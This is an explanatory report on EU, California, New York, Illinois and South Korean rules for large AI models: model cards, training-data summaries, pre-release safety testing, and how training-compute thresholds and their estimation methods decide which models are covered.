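# Model cards, training-data disclosure and safety testing before release as legal requirements for large AI models

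## The three requirements and how they entered law

Since 2024, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers of large AI models to disclose more about their models. A developer is the company or group that trains and releases a model; the term in EU law is "provider". The laws differ in reach and wording, but they draw on the same three requirements: a document describing the model, an account of the data used to train it, and safety tests before release. All three began as voluntary practices, which companies followed unevenly.

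### What a large AI model is

A large AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a huge set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which an automatic procedure sets rather than an engineer. The developer starts with more or less random weights and has the program attempt one simple task repeatedly on an enormous body of material, the training data. For a language model, the task is to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. After each batch of attempts, the procedure shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. This process is called training, and the total number of arithmetic operations it takes is the training compute. A further stage usually follows, in which people judge the model's answers and the developer adjusts the weights towards the answers they preferred. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes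 both stages for GPT-4, then the company's most capable model.

A program made this way can do many things that nobody specifically built into it. OpenAI did not train GPT-4 specifically for the exams it used to test the model, yet GPT-4 scored at around the 90th percentile on a simulated US bar exam. The EU therefore uses the term "general-purpose AI model" for a model that can do a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into many products.

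The same breadth leaves a developer partly unsure what its model can do. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's overall prediction error with high accuracy from small models that used as little as one ten-thousandth of the compute, but it said that some capabilities remain hard to predict. Its example was a reasoning task on which earlier models had done worse as they grew larger, a trend that GPT-4 reversed. A developer can only find out whether a model has such a capability by training and testing it.

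### Whom each requirement serves

Most businesses that rely on a large model did not make it. A bank that puts a chatbot on its website usually pays for access to someone else's model. It cannot inspect the training, but it still has to answer to its customers when the chatbot goes wrong. Model documentation is largely for such downstream developers, the companies that build products on a model they did not train. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the EU requires this documentation because downstream developers need to understand a model's capabilities and limitations, partly so that they can meet their own obligations under the EU's AI Act. The model's developer must also keep a fuller technical file for regulators and give it to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for AI, on request. Neither document has to be public. California, by contrast, requires the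 developer to post a report on its own website.

Training-data disclosure addresses a different complaint, that novelists and newspapers can rarely tell from a model's output whether a developer copied their work for training. Developers have little commercial reason to tell them. The European Commission ties the EU duty directly to copyright, because developers train these models on vast amounts of data that may include protected works. The EU requires developers to publish a summary of the content they used, which doesn't have to list every item. Researchers who study bias also want this information, because training data affects what a model gets wrong, and about whom. The duty has fewer exceptions than the others. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 53*, a developer that releases its model under a free and open-source licence can be exempt from the documentation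 duties, unless the model falls in the most capable class, but it must still publish the training-data summary.

Safety tests matter to people who may never use the model. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it was limiting the release of a new model, Mythos Preview, because the model could find and exploit security flaws in software. NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) describes the alarm this caused in Silicon Valley and Washington. Anthropic could hold the model back only because it had learned of this ability before release. Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example through hacking or making weapons. Testing before release matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall the copies. Regulators and the public could benefit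 from the results, but before release the model is normally kept on the developer's own machines, so they cannot run the tests themselves unless the developer gives them access.

### From model cards to system cards

The written forms of the first two requirements date from 2018, and Timnit Gebru worked on both. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every dataset come with a document like the sheet supplied with even the simplest electronic component, which gives its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. The paper lists many questions for dataset creators to answer, such as who funded the collection, whether the people in the data had consented, and whether those people could later withdraw. Gebru and colleagues wanted creators to read the questions before collecting any data, so that an awkward answer could still change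 what they did. They opposed automating the process for the same reason. They did not intend a datasheet as proof of what a dataset contains.

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed a companion document for the trained model. They were worried about bias that people discovered only after a model's release. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and she and other researchers later showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. Any documentation supplied with models gave buyers little warning of such problems. A model card would state, in one to two pages, what a model was for, how its developer had tested it, and how the results differed between groups of people.

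"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes two worked examples that show why breaking results down by group matters. One model detected smiles in photographs, and its "smiling" labels were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. The other scored online comments for toxicity. Its first version performed poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", a fault its developers worked to correct in later versions. The toxicity model's card described its training data only as proprietary and including comments from forums such as Wikipedia and The New York Times. The template allowed for this, with a note that training data "may not be possible to provide in practice". Developers were therefore disclosing more about their models than about the training data from the start.

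Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged a second weakness, that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it. They doubted that anyone could, at least in the near term, standardise cards well enough to prevent misleading ones, and suggested outside audits as a complement.

Model cards spread anyway. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, built a tool for writing them, and *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of about 32,000 cards, found that they had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded a model. A card of a page or two works less well for a general-purpose model than for a smile detector, because a general-purpose model has no single use to describe and can fail in many ways. Leading developers moved to a longer document, the system card, which is mostly about safety tests and safeguards. OpenAI attached an early and extensive one to its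 GPT-4 report. It covered risks such as bias, disinformation and cybersecurity, and described how outside experts had tried to make the model misbehave.

In the same report, OpenAI no longer disclosed how it had built the model. Three years earlier, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), its paper on the predecessor GPT-3, had included a chart of the compute used and a table of the training data. The table listed five datasets, with each one's size, share of the training mix and number of passes during training. Filtered web pages from Common Crawl, about 410 billion tokens, made up 60% of the mix. WebText2, a smaller set of pages collected from links, made up 22%, the book collections Books1 and Books2 8% each, and English-language Wikipedia about 3%.

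The table showed that GPT-3's training went through Wikipedia more than three times but covered less than half of the Common Crawl pages. It was vaguest about Books1 and Books2, the datasets book authors would have examined most closely. The paper described them only as "internet-based books corpora" and did not say whose books they contained.

OpenAI published no such table for GPT-4. It said the data included publicly available material and material licensed from third parties, but withheld the model's size, the hardware, the training compute, the construction of the dataset and the training method. It gave two reasons, "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models", and said it planned to share more with outside parties who could advise on how to weigh those considerations against the scientific value of openness. Nobody outside the company could tell how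 much each reason had influenced the decision. Safety reporting had grown while technical disclosure had shrunk, and both changes were entirely the developer's choice.

### The route into law

The first binding rule in the United States was Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023). It directed the Commerce Department to make companies report on their training of the most powerful models, their protection of the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model as an adversary would. These reports went to the government, not the public. Until official testing guidance existed, companies had to include the results of any tests they had already run on a few named dangers, including help with biological weapons. As the department prepared to apply the rule, Boak (2024) reported in *AI companies to start safety test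 reports under Defense Production Act* that companies did not yet have to meet a common testing standard.

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms that the AI Office gained the power to enforce those duties a year later. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market before August 2025 into compliance. All developers of general-purpose models must meet the documentation and data duties, subject to the open-source exceptions. Only those whose models pose "systemic risk", the EU's label for large-scale harm from the most capable models, must also run safety evaluations.

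In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data covering twelve topics. That month he also vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic harm that went further than any law in force today. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws from the Washington think tank CSIS, SB 1047 would have placed duties on operators of computing clusters and auditors as well as developers, and would have required a means of shutting a model down completely. Newsom objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security". He instead commissioned an expert report, which was published in June 2025 and emphasized transparency.

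By then President Trump had revoked Biden's order, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. CSIS notes that most of the state bills still take their compute threshold from the order.

Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, then introduced a milder bill, SB 53, which dropped the shutdown duty. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, the state laws' term for a general-purpose model above a very high level of training compute. The largest developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, their own rules for assessing and limiting severe risks, and summarise the resulting risk assessments in the report. A system card or model card can serve as the report if it contains the required information. The legislature said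 it was acting because, although the major developers already published such frameworks voluntarily, not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. SB 53 mostly makes an existing industry practice mandatory, which probably helps explain why it succeeded where SB 1047 had failed.

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. Its final text closely follows California's SB 53. Illinois added SB 315 in 2026, which has a similar structure but also requires evaluation by an independent third party. Legislators in California and New York had considered that requirement and dropped it.

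The binding requirements in the United States are all state laws, which the federal government has tried to discourage. An executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge them in court. The Mythos episode pushed the White House towards reviewing new models before release, but only with the companies' consent. Under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, companies may volunteer a new model for a government review of up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The order expressly rules out reading its testing provisions as authority for compulsory licensing.

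Of the five laws in force or about to take effect, only the EU's contains all three requirements. California divides them between two statutes, and New York and Illinois omit training-data disclosure.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Document about the model | Account of training data | Safety tests before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Applies since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 | Yes, for regulators and downstream developers | Yes, a public summary | Yes, for models with systemic risk |
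| California AB 2013 | In force since January 2026 | No | Yes, a public summary | No |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Yes, a public transparency report | No | Yes, for large developers, under their own safety frameworks |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Yes, much as in SB 53 | No | Yes, much as in SB 53 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Yes, much as in SB 53 | No | Yes, with compulsory third-party evaluation |

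## How training compute decides which models are covered

The EU and the three states reserve their heaviest duties for the most capable models, so regulators need to identify those models, preferably before release. They use a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission explains that it did not think it feasible to list every task a general-purpose model must be able to do. Training compute combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in a single number, which developers can estimate fairly easily. The Commission accepts that this number is an imperfect proxy for capability. California's AB 2013 has no compute threshold and covers generative AI of any size released to Californians since the start of 2022.

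Training compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. The totals are so large that the laws give them as powers of ten. The figure 10^25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros, and 10^26 is ten times as much.

### Estimating compute from the model and its data

The usual estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the number of operations that training performs on each parameter for each token, as explained by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre. The model first makes its prediction, in a step called the forward pass. This takes about two operations per parameter, because the computer multiplies the parameter by an input and adds the result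 to a running total. The training procedure then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter contributed to the error. This backward pass costs about twice as much, four operations per parameter, because the computer has to work out both how to change the parameter and how much of the error to pass back to the layer before.

Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

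6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

Many models use only some of their parameters on each token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The idle parameters add no computation, so N should include only the active ones. If such a model uses 40 billion parameters per token and trains on the same 15 trillion tokens, the estimate falls to 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

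The formula leaves out some of the compute used for attention, the step in which a language model relates each token to the others in the same text. The omitted compute grows with the length of the text. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues found that the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation. Meta trained that model mostly on passages of about 8,000 tokens, and the formula would underestimate compute by more for a model trained mainly on very long texts.

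### Estimating compute from the hardware

A developer can also start from the chips:

C = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the peak speed that the chips reach in practice. In language-model training it is usually between 20% and 60%, because chips spend time waiting for data or for earlier calculations to finish. Nvidia's H100, a chip that many developers have used for training, has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second in the common 16-bit number format. For 20,000 such chips running for 90 days at 40% utilisation, the calculation is

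20,000 × 7,776,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP

At that rate, the chips would reach 10^23 FLOP in about three and a half hours, 10^25 in about 15 days, and 10^26 in about 145 days.

Chips work faster with less precise numbers. An 8-bit format roughly doubles the peak speed, so a developer estimating training compute from chip speed has to use the speed for the format it trained in. Under the EU guidelines, every operation counts equally, whatever its precision.

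The first method works from a plan, before training starts. The hardware method counts everything the chips did, including unusual kinds of training, but it can't separate one use of the chips from another, and it misses work done on another company's machines. In a comparison of 23 models, the two methods' results typically differed by a factor of about 1.4. Erben and colleagues recommended the hardware method as regulators' main one, partly because developers guard their chip figures less closely than the model's design or the size of its dataset. The Commission lets the developer choose the method, but the developer must believe the estimate is accurate to within 30%. The typical gap between the methods is wider than that, so the choice could decide whether a model close to a threshold is covered.

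The table applies three thresholds to these examples, assuming that each is a language model with a wide range of uses.

| Example | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^23: general-purpose model (EU) | Above 10^25: presumed systemic risk (EU) | Above 10^26: frontier model (US states) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mixture of experts, 40 billion active parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 3.6 × 10^24 | Yes | No | No |
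| 20,000 chips for 90 days | 6.2 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 20,000 chips for 180 days | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### The two EU thresholds

The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model contains no numerical threshold, but the European Commission added one in its guidelines. The Commission will normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or produce images or video from text. It chose 10^23 because developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data.

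An annex contains calculations for eight unnamed existing models, which show how much the amount of training data matters. One model has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, just below the threshold. Another has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which puts it above the threshold at 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

The 10^23 FLOP threshold is only a guide. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 FLOP, and an unusually versatile model below the threshold can still qualify. The Commission's guidelines do not bind developers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

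The Act itself sets the higher threshold, 10^25 FLOP. A general-purpose model belongs to the systemic-risk class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training compute is above the threshold.

The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Companies budget their computing well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run begins. A notification can therefore arrive before the model is finished. It must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain how the developer reached it. A developer whose first estimate is below the threshold must keep monitoring the total, because later training may push the total above it.

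When it notifies the Commission, the developer may argue that its model does not belong in the class. It carries the burden of proof and would normally rely on actual or forecast benchmark results, which compare the model with others on standard tests. It cannot cite its safeguards as evidence that the model poses no systemic risk, because the Commission regards them as a way of managing that risk. The extra duties apply while the Commission decides and end if it accepts the argument, but the developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

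This route may become more important as the leading models improve, because the Commission treats "the most advanced models" as a standard that changes over time. A model trained with slightly more than 10^25 FLOP could have a stronger case for leaving the class in later years. The Commission can also change the threshold without reopening the whole law, through a type of secondary legislation called a delegated act.

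The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It must find, using criteria in an annex to the Act, that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the top class. The mixture-of-experts model in the table, at 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, would not be presumed to have systemic risk, but the Commission could still designate it if it performed as well as the leading models. The developer could ask for a reassessment after six months if it had new reasons.

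### When another company takes on the duties

Companies often fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on their own data. If every such company became the developer of a new model, many small firms would have to comply. The European Commission therefore set another indicative threshold, under which a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the developer of the modified version if it uses more than a third of the original's training compute.

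For the model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, a third of the training compute is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which by the 6 × N × D formula is enough to train all of its parameters on another 5 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning the same model on a billion tokens would use about 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly 1/15,000 of the original compute. The Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications would reach a third and described the rule as mainly forward-looking.

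If the modifying company doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the cutoff is instead a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original has systemic risk and about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it does not. A company that exceeds the cutoff has to document only its modification and the data it added. But if the original had systemic risk, the modified version is presumed to have it too, and the company must notify the Commission and take on the additional duties.

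The rule applies only to outside companies. When the original developer trains its model further, the Commission treats the result as the same model, from the start of the main training run to the end of its use. The developer must update the documentation to reflect those changes.

A developer is covered, wherever it is based, once it offers its model in the EU, whether as a download, through a chatbot or through an API, a connection that lets other companies' software use the model. A developer can avoid the duties by clearly excluding the EU from the model's distribution and use. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, the duties pass to that company.

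### Exemptions for open-weight models

To qualify for the EU's exemption from its documentation duties, a developer must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. The European Commission rules out licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, or that require a further licence once a product exceeds a certain number of users. A licence may restrict dangerous uses if the restrictions are proportionate and do not single out particular groups.

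The model must also be free of charge, broadly defined. A developer loses the exemption if it offers the model only on its own website and charges for access or shows paid advertisements there. The developer also loses the exemption if it requires users to provide personal data, unless it needs the data strictly for security and makes no commercial gain from it.

The exemption covers the technical file for regulators, the documentation for downstream developers and, for companies outside the EU, the duty to appoint a representative there. It does not cover the copyright policy or the training-data summary, because the weights reveal little about the data used to train them. Since the 3.6 × 10^25 model is presumed to have systemic risk, its developer would have to provide full documentation even if it released the model for free. The mixture-of-experts model could qualify for the exemption.

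The state laws' definition of a frontier model makes no exception for open-weight models. Under these laws, a developer deploys a model by letting outsiders use, alter or copy it, which fits an open-weight release.

### The state laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Because integer operations count, a developer cannot lower its total by switching to whole-number arithmetic. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. If the developer of the 6.2 × 10^25 model in the table spent another 4 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, the total would pass 10^26 and the model would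 become a frontier model.

A company becomes a frontier developer when it begins a training run for which it "has used, or intends to use" that much compute. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers must produce a safety framework and risk summaries, while the others publish just the basic transparency report.

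Under the affiliates rule, a small laboratory owned by a large company is in the upper tier, while a start-up that trains a model of the same size with investors' money stays in the lower tier until its own revenue grows. The legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but recognised that they might pose serious risks in the future and that further legislation might then be needed.

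SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, used the cost of the model as a criterion instead of the company's revenue. According to a California State Assembly analysis, it would initially have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. It set a separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for anyone fine-tuning a covered model.

SB 53 has no separate threshold for outside fine-tuners. Its wording suggests that most of them are not covered, because it defines a frontier developer as a person who has personally used, or plans to use, the required compute. New York uses the same definition. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that this definition does not cover companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models.

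Comparison charts from 2025 are unreliable for New York because an amendment signed in March 2026 removed the law's cost tests. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), the bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. A model also had to have cost more than $100 million in compute and meet the 10^26 test. The current text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses California's definition of a frontier model and its $500 million revenue test.

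New York's law applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. It exempts Empire AI, a research computing consortium, and accredited New York colleges and universities engaged in academic research on AI.

Illinois uses the same figures, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* finds the Illinois definitions materially identical to California's and New York's. A developer covered in either of those states will almost certainly be covered in Illinois if it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model there.

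The California Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether and how to update California's definition, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page.

### South Korea

South Korea also uses 10^26, but combines it with two other conditions. Its AI Basic Act and the decree that implements it took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* reports that the safety duties for the most powerful AI apply only to systems that were trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, represent the state of the art, and could affect life, safety or fundamental rights widely and significantly. In the EU, by contrast, a model that passes the compute threshold is in the top class unless its developer can show otherwise.

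The Korean duties can also pass to a company that substantially modifies a model. One example in the government's guidelines is changing a third of the model's parameters, whereas the EU's threshold is a third of its training compute. Another Korean example is fine-tuning that changes a system's risks, with no minimum amount of compute, so even a small amount could be enough. The guidelines are not binding, and the responsible ministry has promised not to impose fines for the first year.

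### What goes into the total

The formulas are simple for a single training run, but developers now build models in several stages, often with help from other models. The EU guidelines give the most detail on which compute to count. To decide whether a model has systemic risk, the European Commission generally expects developers to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. For less capable models, it counts only the compute that directly changed the parameters.

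These two ways of counting can give very different results. AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, is an extreme case. Erben and colleagues estimate that generating each move for its training games took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took about 10^11. Counting only the compute used to update the parameters would therefore miss more than 99% of the total. Developers of language models increasingly use similar methods, in which a model learns from its own attempts.

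The compute used to generate synthetic data, which is training material written by another model, counts towards the EU total if the data is not public. A developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. The compute used to generate publicly accessible data does not count, because a developer may be unable to tell that data apart from other public text. Erben and colleagues had leaned towards leaving out reusable synthetic data altogether, but noted that the Act's introductory text lists synthetic data generation among the things to count.

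In distillation, a developer trains a new model, often a smaller one, to imitate an existing "teacher" model. The EU total for the new model excludes the compute used to train the teacher. Suppose a developer trains a 20-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, including 1 trillion unpublished tokens generated by the 400-billion-parameter teacher. The training takes 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Generating those 1 trillion tokens requires only forward passes, at two operations per parameter per token, and adds 8 × 10^23 FLOP. The total is 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of the systemic-risk threshold, although training the teacher took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

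Developers can also merge existing models into one. Erben and colleagues considered a mixture of experts built from ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP. They suggested counting only the compute used to train the largest model, partly because such a combination may draw on existing abilities without creating new ones. The Commission instead counts the compute behind all the combined weights, for a total of 10^26 FLOP.

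When calculating the EU total, a developer can leave out the compute used for safety testing, for research experiments whose results it discards, and for training separate models that score the main model's answers during reinforcement learning.

The state laws give no comparable instructions. They explicitly include later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but do not mention synthetic data or merged models, and they give no formula or margin of error. New York's original bill also covered some models distilled from a frontier model, but the amendment dropped that provision. A developer near the 10^26 threshold in the United States therefore has more room for interpretation than one near the 10^25 threshold in the EU.

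In all these jurisdictions, developers calculate their own training compute. Every developer that notifies the EU gives it a figure and explains the method, but the state laws do not require developers to report their compute. From January 2027, large frontier developers in New York must file a statement of their ownership and contact details, along with any other information the state's new AI office requires, and the office will publish a list of those that have filed. A developer that calculates its total as below 10^26 operations does not have to file.

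## Whether compute picks out the right models

An accurate compute figure measures how much arithmetic went into a model, which is only loosely related to what the model can do. Researchers who favour compute thresholds accept this, but defend the thresholds as an easy way to decide which models deserve a closer look.

### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, describe how training compute correlates indirectly with risk. More compute lowers a model's prediction error, along regular curves called scaling laws. A model with lower error usually does better on practical tasks, and a more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it or if it fails at a job people trust it with. Each of these correlations is loose, so Heim and Koessler call compute "only a very crude proxy for risk".

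They see mostly practical advantages in using compute. A developer can estimate its training compute before training starts, early enough to tighten security around the weights, whereas a capability test needs a finished model. Cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, so they could help check a developer's figure without seeing its data or design. Developers also have a reason not to evade the rules by cutting compute, since doing so without improving their methods would give them a worse model.

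A high threshold also spares most small companies and university groups. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips for a final training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 operations and $70 million at 10^26, assuming a low rental price. *Data on AI Models*, from the research institute Epoch AI, gives a higher figure of tens of millions of dollars for a model just above 10^25 in 2025.

Under Heim and Koessler's scheme, a developer that crossed the threshold would notify the regulator, test its model and take a few precautions. The test results would determine which further safeguards it needed. US environmental regulators similarly check whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before they carry out a full risk assessment. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, also recommends compute as a filter.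 Neither proposes that every duty depend on compute. Heim and Koessler point out that copyright and privacy problems arise at any scale, which supports the EU's decision to require training-data summaries from developers below 10^25 FLOP too.

If a harmless model crosses the compute threshold, its developer runs some unnecessary tests, but closer inspection can correct the mistake. Nobody has to inspect a dangerous model that stays below the threshold, so that mistake can go uncorrected. The European Commission can designate such a model individually, but the state laws make 10^26 operations part of the definition of a frontier model, so they do not cover a model below that figure, however capable it is.

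### Dangerous models below the threshold

Better algorithms let developers reach the same performance with less compute. Research cited in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* found that algorithmic improvements had the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months, for both language models and image classifiers. At that rate, the compute needed for a given performance falls by a factor of 16 in three years. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so a developer could have matched it with less than 10^25 about ten months later.

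The leading developers have used such savings to build better models rather than to shrink their training runs. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. The models that fall below a fixed threshold are therefore mostly those that match earlier frontier models. If a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 operations, a smaller company might reproduce it three years later with about 6 × 10^24, and no compute threshold for severe risks would apply. Defenders would have had those three years to prepare if someone had noticed the ability in the first model.

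Distillation can shorten the delay. The law firm Fenwick notes in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* that a student model could be nearly as capable as its teacher yet stay below 10^25 FLOP. It adds that the EU could still classify the student as having high-impact capabilities based on benchmarks and other evidence.

Developers can also improve a model after its main training run, by fine-tuning it, giving it tools or finding better ways to prompt it. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such techniques can improve a model as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute would. At the top of that range, a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP could perform like an unimproved model trained with 10^26. Fine-tuning usually takes only about 1% of the compute of the main run. They advised regulators to count only the main run and, if necessary, set the threshold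 lower to leave a margin. That advice is now dated, because developers put much more compute into reinforcement learning after the main run. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses the compute for the main run as its example of how a proxy can go wrong. The EU and the states count later training as well.

*Beyond Training* (2026) surveyed the existing training-compute thresholds and found that none of them counts the compute a model uses once it is in service. A model often does better if it reasons at length before answering, or if the user runs the same question many times and keeps the best answer. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that heavy use of these methods could make a model below a threshold as capable as models above it. But a model of GPT-4's class probably could not make good use of 100,000 times its normal compute without a lot of further research.

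Epoch AI's index of model capabilities suggests that using more compute to run a model makes it much more capable. The index's top score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason at length. Reasoning models are also trained differently, so the extra compute cannot explain the whole difference. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level. Regulators would struggle to include the compute used to run a model in a threshold, because the total would depend on how people used the model, which the developer cannot know before release.

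Narrow scientific models can be dangerous with very little compute. Researchers once had MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, search for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic. In under six hours it found tens of thousands, including known biochemical agents and new compounds that the researchers predicted would be at least as deadly. Biden's executive order had a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

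Heim and Koessler were unsure whether a compute threshold could work for specialised biological tools. These tools typically need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, so a threshold low enough to be useful would cover many laboratories, and data quality seems to affect the tools' abilities more than compute does. The EU and state duties on severe risks apply only to general-purpose models, so a specialised biology tool falls outside them at any size. Newsom made much the same objection when he vetoed SB 1047, saying that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous, but SB 53 also leaves such models out.

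### Ordinary models above the threshold

A fixed threshold also covers more models every year, partly because computing gets cheaper. Epoch AI finds that AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, a training run that costs $70 million would cost about $32 million two years later.

The number of models above the EU's lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, has grown quickly. Epoch AI counted two models above it in 2020 and more than 40 released in 2023. By May 2025 the total was at least 324, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025).

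Epoch AI lists 33 models as above 10^25 FLOP of training compute, and another 22 that it believes are below that threshold but could be above it. The list runs to about the middle of 2025. Only two of the 33 have estimates above 10^26 FLOP. They are xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's later model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

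These counts are rough, because many developers publish too little for a direct calculation. Epoch AI often infers compute from benchmark scores, and when it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It gives no figure for eight of the 33 models. Six others have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25, so a modest error could change whether they are above the threshold. Outsiders therefore cannot say exactly which models are in the EU's top class.

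Some models are on the list more for their size than for any obvious danger. The list includes the video generators Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3, which can produce convincing fake footage but cannot write malware.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts how many models will exceed each of the two higher compute thresholds, and Epoch AI has forecast how many will exceed 10^26.

| Count or forecast | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
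|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's list, mid-2025 | 33, and 22 uncertain | 2 |
| Epoch AI's forecast for the start of 2027 | Not given | About 30 (10 to 80) |
| *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, end of 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 |
| Epoch AI's forecast for the start of 2030 | Not given | 235 (61 to 528) |

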